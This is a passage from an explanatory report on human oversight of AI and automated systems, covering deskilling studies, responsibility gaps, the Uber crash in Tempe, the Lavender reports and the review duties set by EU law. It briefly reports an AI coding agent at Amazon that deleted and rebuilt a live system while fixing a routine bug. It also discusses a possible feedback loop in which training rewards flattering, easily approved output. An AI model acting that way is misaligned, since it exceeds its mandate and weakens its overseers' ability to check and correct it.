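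The main analysis covered only those unaided examinations, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They were performed by nineteen doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

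A heavier workload is a more likely explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without the software. Doctors with fuller lists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The decline was about as large after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment could not remove any effect of busier clinics.

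Detection was also fairly low when the software was on. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software because using it had already made the doctors worse at working without it. But anything that lowered detection on all days, such as crowded schedules, would produce the same pattern.

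The decline was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, as one would expect if those centres had been partly lucky in the first three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

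Some critics accept the decline but question whether it is a loss. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend more to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. The study measured neither, so this is only a possibility. In the same exchange of letters, three of the study's researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and that better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

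A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance after adjustment for differences between patients.

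The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. A doctor who uses the software on Monday may still partly wait for its marks on Tuesday, but lose that habit once the software is permanently removed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A measure that ignores small polyps could also miss a decline in finding them.

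The Polish study is therefore weak evidence of lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average career of 27 years, and a change in habits or a busier clinic explains the figures at least as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of this kind in medicine. A habit of waiting for the machine would still matter for oversight. Reviewers normally work with the software on, so they would have no reason to drop the habit.

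### Learning with the answer at hand

Experienced endoscopists already have a skill to lose. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined whether people acquire a skill at all if AI helps them from the start. The 52 participants all programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

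The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is a large part of checking an AI's work. Participants without the assistant ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by having to fix them.

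Screen recordings revealed six ways of using the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
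| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions, and two people scoring 86% are too few to base training policy on. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it can't show that people who delegate their first tasks will still not understand them after five years.

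Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases, participants again chose how to use the assistant.

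### Fewer beginners

People also learn by working in junior jobs, and companies that use AI heavily may offer fewer of them. At Anthropic, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff after early 2025, according to the company's employment report, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Co-founder Jack Clark explained in an interview that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now place more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation.

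These figures are shares, and Anthropic was growing fast. If its technical staff had tripled along with the company as a whole, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. So Anthropic may not be training fewer people than before, but slower-growing companies could end up training fewer if they adopted the same mix. Fortune (2026) reports that hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has slowed over the past year, though this could have other causes.

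The harm to oversight is delayed. Anthropic hires people whose judgement comes from years of doing by hand what agents now do. An employer can save money by hiring only such people, and will notice no harm until they become scarce. If most employers do this, few will train their successors. The benefits office would face the same problem if it abolished its caseworkers' jobs and then recruited only former caseworkers as reviewers.

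### Why nobody notices

People may lose a skill without anyone noticing for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When their firm withdrew the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, so the problem doesn't depend on recent technology.

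In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues explain how the loss grew. The system worked well, so the accountants and their managers came to rely on it and became complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the system was doing, to whether its output was right, and to keeping up their own competence. As their skills eroded, they depended on the system more and were less able to question it, which gave them even less practice.

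Managers usually notice incompetence because the work gets worse, but here the system was doing the work, and the accounts still came out on time. The accountants had no reason to notice either, because they never attempted the tasks they could no longer do. The same could happen in a benefits office. Reviewers who can no longer calculate an award will find fewer mistakes in the software's calculations, so the office will record fewer corrections. A manager could easily read this as a sign that the software has improved. She would discover the reviewers' loss of skill only if she tested them without the software or if it broke down.

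One firm's history can show how such a circle works, but not how common it is. Many workers are aware of the danger. Lenharo cites a survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though people who worry about this may not know which skills they have already lost.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and on interviews with 53 of them. Some feared a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like the work of a very talented junior, and said only someone with experience would have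 recognised the problem. Some engineers occasionally do tasks themselves that Claude could do, to stay sharp.

The study measured opinions, not skills. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The study still suggests that workers can notice the circle, especially if they learned their trade before it began. They may find another change harder to notice. Several participants said that junior colleagues now take their questions to Claude. One senior engineer thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster that way, but senior staff also get fewer chances to find out what a junior doesn't understand.

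### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising AI agents erodes the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs, and that the damage may be self-reinforcing. The argument has several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Endsley and Kiris's experiment is evidence that passive supervision leads to poorer understanding of the present situation. It gave people supervising a machine different degrees of control and measured what happened when they had to take over. Research on the vigilance decrement suggests the same.

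The evidence that skills fade or fail to develop mostly concerns people who use AI to get a task done. Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning to program, and the Polish endoscopists were examining patients. Mitchell and colleagues reasonably reply that the user of an AI agent is also its overseer. But using an agent and overseeing it can affect skills differently. Someone who lets an agent write all her code gets little practice, though she may learn a good deal if she reads the code closely and asks why it works, as Shen and Tamkin's better-scoring participants apparently did. The claim that skills fade or fail to develop therefore fits careless oversight much better than careful oversight.

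The idea that overseers with weaker skills catch fewer errors is plausible but largely an inference. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, but that compares different people. None of the studies here followed the same reviewers for months, measured their fading skills, and found that they caught fewer of the machine's mistakes as a result.

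The last link is the most speculative. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers treat approval as success, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which the next overseer would examine even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and cite evidence that people prefer flattering models to more candid ones, which makes the first step believable. The loop would also require developers not to check approvals against an independent measure, and they note that some training now uses feedback from AI models instead of people.

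These findings indicate that passive supervision quickly weakens a person's grasp of the situation, and that delegating a task can prevent her from learning it. It is still unclear whether ordinary oversight gradually makes experienced people worse at overseeing.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some of Anthropic's engineers don't mind losing skills. One admitted that theirs were atrophying but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another questioned the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that coding will return to the way it was. Programmers have given up skills before. Most no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, because modern programming languages do it for them, and few people think software would be better if they all relearned how. Drivers who use satellite navigation become worse at finding their way, but they can usually ask for directions if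 they get lost.

The comparison with programming languages works only where nobody has to check the result. Programmers rarely inspect how a language handles memory. But in the 2025 survey, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. They still needed enough skill to judge the rest. Models have since improved, so the share that needs checking may have shrunk, but checking what remains still takes skill. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about search engines, which people adapted to without much harm. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise.

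A skill is safe to lose if nobody needs it to recognise the machine's mistakes, and if people could relearn it, or find someone who still has it, before a failure did serious harm. Mental arithmetic meets both conditions in the benefits office, because a reviewer can check a sum with a calculator. Reviewers still need to know that holiday pay can make one month's income look too high, because the software may have made that mistake. Whether they can safely lose the ability to calculate a whole award by hand depends on how long the software might be down and whether anyone still has the skill. Claims could wait a day while a few experienced caseworkers refreshed everyone's memory, but families would miss their rent if the software broke down for a month after the last of those caseworkers had retired.

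The same skill can be safe to lose in one workplace and dangerous to lose in another, depending on how much time there is to recover it. An engineer who has forgotten part of a programming language can look it up the same afternoon, and she is probably right that the skill would come back. The pilots of Air France 447 had less than five minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash.

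## Responsibility without control

After the official report on Air France 447, American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the speed probes on this aircraft model could ice up and was beginning to replace them. A benefits reviewer who gets forty seconds and a one-line summary for a case could be blamed in a similar way if she approves a wrong refusal. Her name on the refusal shows that she approved it, but few people will ask who decided how much time and information she got.

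Accountability is a relation between at least two parties. One must explain a decision, and the other can question the explanation and impose consequences if it is inadequate. The reviewer may have to answer to her manager, and the head of the office to a minister or a court. If the manager never opens the file, he can discipline the reviewer but can't properly question her. A claimant may be able to ask questions but, without a way to appeal, can't do anything about an inadequate answer.

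Whether someone deserves blame depends on what she knew and could have done, but how institutions work determines whether she has to answer for what happened. People may therefore have to answer for everything despite having very little control, or have a great deal of control and answer to nobody.

### When nobody qualifies for blame

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this rule no longer applies to machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict the machines' behaviour and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias argues that society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a harm occurs and no one meets the conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of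 Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as the claim that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

Suppose the benefits software retrains itself every month on past decisions, and in March it begins to treat claims from one postcode as doubtful. No engineer wrote that rule, the office tested the February version, not the March one, and the reviewer sees only refusals that look plausible. None of them knew enough to be blamed for these refusals.

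But people can also be responsible for taking a risk. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having predicted which child the dog would bite. Although the office could not have foreseen the trouble with this postcode, it should have been able to foresee that software that changes every month will sometimes get worse, and it chose to test only one version. A gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took reasonable precautions. Even then, the office can be accountable without anyone being to blame, by finding out what happened, explaining it to the claimants and paying them what they are owed.

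### When blame falls on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, even if nobody planned it that way.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But a relief valve had jammed open, and a worker had mistakenly left other valves closed two days earlier, which no indicator in the control room showed. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.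 Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times attributed it "primarily" to human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators erred, but observes that "human error" usually refers to operators and rarely to designers.

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had triggered the fault by quickly entering a wrong series of commands, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians couldn't have noticed the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after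 sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame for a harm, which creates pressure to find someone. The same system can then produce a moral crumple zone, where a person takes more blame than they deserve. If a newspaper asks who refused the claims from that postcode, the office can truthfully name the reviewer. Once it has disciplined her, it has less reason to ask why nobody tested the March version.

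### Quasi-automation

An organisation may employ a person partly so that someone can take the blame. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, defines quasi-automation as using people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated process. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness said that the person in such a process spends "three to five seconds" looking it over, and that the purpose of this step is to evade legal rules and human rights principles.

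Wagner's examples include police officers who search air passengers after software has flagged them from booking records and social media. The officers are formally allowed to ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because each search also tests whether the software's prediction was right. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no framework makes the developers liable. This account rests partly on informal conversations with people who know the work, so it is better evidence of how people can be liable for decisions they have little control over than of how often this happens.

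Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation.

| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation |
|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task |
| Qualification | She has little training for it |
| Liability | She bears heavy legal liability if it goes wrong |
| Support | She gets little psychological or other help with demanding work |
| Adaptation | She must adapt to the system more than it serves her |
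| Information | She can't see everything relevant to the decision |
| Agency | She lacks the authority to change the decision, or almost never changes it |

The benefits reviewer with forty seconds and no payslips plainly fails on time and information. Two of the other criteria are harder to apply. Heavy liability is suspicious only in combination with little control, since surgeons have a great deal of both. Wagner accepts this, and argues that people with more agency should also accept more liability. Rare disagreement is ambiguous too, because a careful reviewer of very accurate software would also approve nearly everything. (Other records can help to tell the two apart.)

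### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

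| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
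| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not just to lessen the impact. The software's designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

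An attentive operator or the Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have saved Herzberg. The operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber switched off the Volvo's braking system during self-driving tests, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

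The NTSB found that Vasquez had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout. It also found that Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months before the crash. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It knew that operators used their phones, because in the previous year it had caught 18 of them doing so and dismissed nine.

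The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

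The criminal case concerned only Vasquez, the backup driver. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a letter that gives no reasons. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in September 2020 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she'd had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. That account was never tested at trial because she pleaded guilty.

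Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had real control. She was trained and rested, had a clear view of the road, and would have had time to act. But the NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. Her share of the blame doesn't reduce the company's. Uber faced consequences beyond the settlement, as Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state, but only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted. Uber later put a second operator back in its cars and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

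The case also offers little support for the idea of a responsibility gap. Herzberg's exact path was unpredictable, but people often cross roads in the wrong place. Specific people at Uber chose to delay the braking and to send operators out alone. They could have explained those choices, but no criminal court required them to.

### What is known about Lavender

The NTSB had video, vehicle data and the company's cooperation. Without such evidence, it can be hard to establish what the human role was. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects to be killed. The report relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to a reprint by Progressive Hub.

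In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The report also said that the army didn't require officers to check thoroughly why the machine, Lavender, had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the report put Lavender's error rate at 10%.

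The Israeli military disputes this account, describing the computer's output as advisory and saying that people make the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the relevant definitions in accordance with international law.

The military stated a rule and the officer described what he did, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds their accounts at least partly compatible. Lavender may only have collected data, somewhat like a specialised search engine. If so, the important question is what analysis was done before a target went to the team that handled the strike.

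These reports don't establish how many approvals took 20 seconds, whether other analysts had already examined the same targets, or how anyone measured the 10%. If the officer's account is accurate and nobody else checked, his review could catch a woman marked by mistake but almost never a man marked by mistake. He would have had formal authority over a decision he couldn't properly judge. To find out whether this was normal, an investigator would need to know when officers opened and approved each file, what they looked at, and how often they rejected a target.

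### When no one person decided

The officer and Vasquez each had a recognisable role at the end of a process, but often it is unclear which step contained the decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the problem of "many hands". In the Therac-25 accidents, the people involved ranged from several programmers to company executives. Nissenbaum also names three other barriers to accountability: software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

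Suppose the benefits office uses one vendor's agent to collect payslips, another vendor's model to read them and its own software to apply the rules. The model copies a payment correctly but drops the label "holiday pay". The office's software treats any unlabelled payment as regular earnings, as its specification requires. The reviewer sees only a total and approves the refusal. Nobody decided to count the claimant's holiday pay as regular earnings, so the office could not truthfully name anyone if she asked who did.

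Automated systems make some decisions before a human reviewer is involved. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that social networks' software selects the posts that might break the rules, then decides which to remove at once and which to send to a moderator. The moderator can't correct the software's mistakes about posts she never sees.

Authority can also shift to AI agents unintentionally. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a literature review and 14 expert interviews that as agents prove useful, operators review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give up decisions they never meant to hand over. The paper describes a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live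 system, causing a 13-hour outage. The person who assigned the bug hadn't asked for a deletion, and the agent's permissions may have come from someone who had never heard of the bug.

### Matching responsibility to control

One remedy is to name an owner who has the power to stop the system. A long-standing rule in American aviation does this by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and giving him final authority over its operation. But Elish objects that automation has spread control among many people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. If the benefits office named the reviewer as owner, it would create a moral crumple zone. The head of the office would be a better choice, because she can suspend the software, hire more reviewers and change the contract with the vendor. Clyde likewise argues that accountability belongs with the executives and technologists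 who have power over the system. But the head of the office is further from individual claims, so she depends on reviewers to tell her when refusals start to look odd.

Recording the reasons for a decision makes it possible to question it later. For a benefit claim, a useful record would include the software version, what the reviewer saw, which documents she opened and why she agreed with the recommendation. If she has to give reasons only when she disagrees, the record will have the least detail on the wrong recommendations she accepted. If software wrote her reasons for her, the record would be complete but useless as evidence of her own reasoning.

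The Tempe crash illustrates two further limits. Uber had recordings that could have revealed Vasquez's habits, but hardly anyone watched them until after Herzberg's death. Uber also filmed the operator but not the discussions in which it decided to do without a second operator. An office that logs every click by its reviewers but none of its managers' choices will find it easy to blame the reviewers, so it should also record who set the 40-second target and what they knew at the time.

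Holding the organisation that deploys the system liable puts pressure on the people who control staffing, training and time. Wagner suggests applying the rules for fully automated decisions to quasi-automated ones as well, so that a company gains nothing by adding a powerless reviewer. The company could then either acknowledge that its decisions are automated or give the reviewer real authority. Liability works less well if the organisation can treat compensation as a running cost, or if only the vendor could have found the fault.

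Making the organisation liable doesn't have to excuse everyone on the front line. Wagner points to the "just culture" called for in the EU's aviation rules. Front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. Under such a standard, a reviewer would not be punished for missing an error she had no time to find. Vasquez might have been, since she broke the company's rule against using a phone.

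Shared responsibility fits cases such as Tempe better than a search for one culprit. Wagner criticises "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault, and wants the law to take account of the discretion that technical systems exercise. But a reprimand has no effect on software, and software can't pay compensation, so people must still answer for its part. The shares also need to be specific, because if everyone is responsible in general, each person can blame the others. In the holiday-pay case, the vendor could answer for the missing label, the office's policy staff for the rule about unlabelled payments, and the head of the office for a screen that showed only a total. The reviewer would answer for what she could have noticed in the time she had.

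The reviewer's signature can serve a purpose even if she prevents few errors, because it gives the claimant someone to question. Clyde doubts that human review can fix automated decisions, but thinks much of its appeal comes from people wanting decisions that someone can justify to them in conversation.

This can also correct errors that the review missed. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 50 claims and the reviewer catches only five before the letters go out. If 30 of the other 45 claimants phone her, and she listens, opens their files and corrects 20 of the refusals, the number of wrong refusals falls from 45 to 25. Her role was useful even though she caught only 10% of the errors when signing.

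However, the benefit in this example comes from the telephone call. The office could get the same 20 corrections by giving every claimant the name of a caseworker with the authority to reopen a claim, without asking anyone to sign 600 decisions a day. A signature helps if it leads the reviewer to read the claim or feel bound to defend her decision, but it does harm if it makes the claimant believe that someone considered the case when nobody did. And if the reviewer can only read out "income above limit" from her screen, she can't answer the claimant's questions.

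The reply also assumes that the affected person can ask in time. A family that has lost its rent money can still get it back after a good conversation. But a person whom an officer in Gaza approved as a target had no chance to question him, so the value of his approval depended on what he had checked beforehand.

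## What the law requires of a human reviewer

A benefit claimant's rights depend partly on whether a person or a machine refused the claim. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An office that employs a human reviewer can argue that its decisions are not solely automated, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much the reviewer must do for that argument to succeed.

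### Token involvement under the GDPR

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, breaks Article 22 down into three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. Refusing someone a benefit is plainly a decision that affects them significantly, so any dispute would be about whether it rested solely on automated processing.

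If Article 22 does apply, the office can make the automated decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it, or the claimant explicitly consents. Where the office relies on a contract or consent, she can ask for a person to intervene. A person can therefore keep the decision outside the article by being involved before it is made, or intervene afterwards as a remedy.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for instance by having someone routinely apply computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The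 benefits reviewer with forty seconds and no payslips would fail this test even if she were free to reject any claim.

### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts, but banks decide whether to lend. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that it is one if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

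According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They also feared a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step, because SCHUFA could then say it had decided nothing and the bank could say its own staff had decided.

The ruling's scope is less clear. According to a document from the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), it applies even when a person makes the final decision, provided that the decision depends mainly on the score. The judges didn't examine what bank staff did with each application, because they relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the bank's practice. They also didn't set a percentage for "strongly".

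Suppose a contractor gives the benefits office a fraud score for each claimant, and the office refuses nearly everyone with a high score. The contractor may then be making automated decisions. But a reviewer's rare disagreement with the scores is as ambiguous here as it is under Wagner's criteria, so the office would need evidence of how she reached her decisions.

### What the Amsterdam court looked for

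Uber lacked such evidence when drivers took it to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, Uber claimed that a risk team in Cracow investigated each signal of possible fraud by hand. The court found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no concrete examples or numbers for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

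The Cracow team may have worked carefully, but Uber couldn't show it. Records of which trips the team examined, how long it spent and how often it cleared a driver would presumably have helped. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Without that information, a driver could hardly challenge Uber's account of its reviewers.

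The court ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. One legal question was whether the decisions at issue had legal consequences for drivers or otherwise significantly affected them. Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision that has no such effect, whether or not anybody reviewed it.

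### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the GDPR, how a decision is classified depends on what a person did. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, whoever makes the final decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

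The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
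- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

The law is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so a warning in the manual would probably achieve little. A contractor who took the duty seriously might put the relevant payslip next to the proposed refusal.

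When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 60% of false matches and they made their mistakes independently, 16% of them would get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher.

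The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 has no rule on how long a review should take, but an inspector could reasonably treat forty seconds per claim as a lack of support.

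Neither article applies yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

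Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office with older software could therefore wait more than three years. The 2026 regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, which already applies. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text that the amendments kept the wording on competence, training and authority.

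The AI Act exempts military systems. Governments have instead discussed human control over autonomous weapons for years at UN meetings in Geneva.

### The British test

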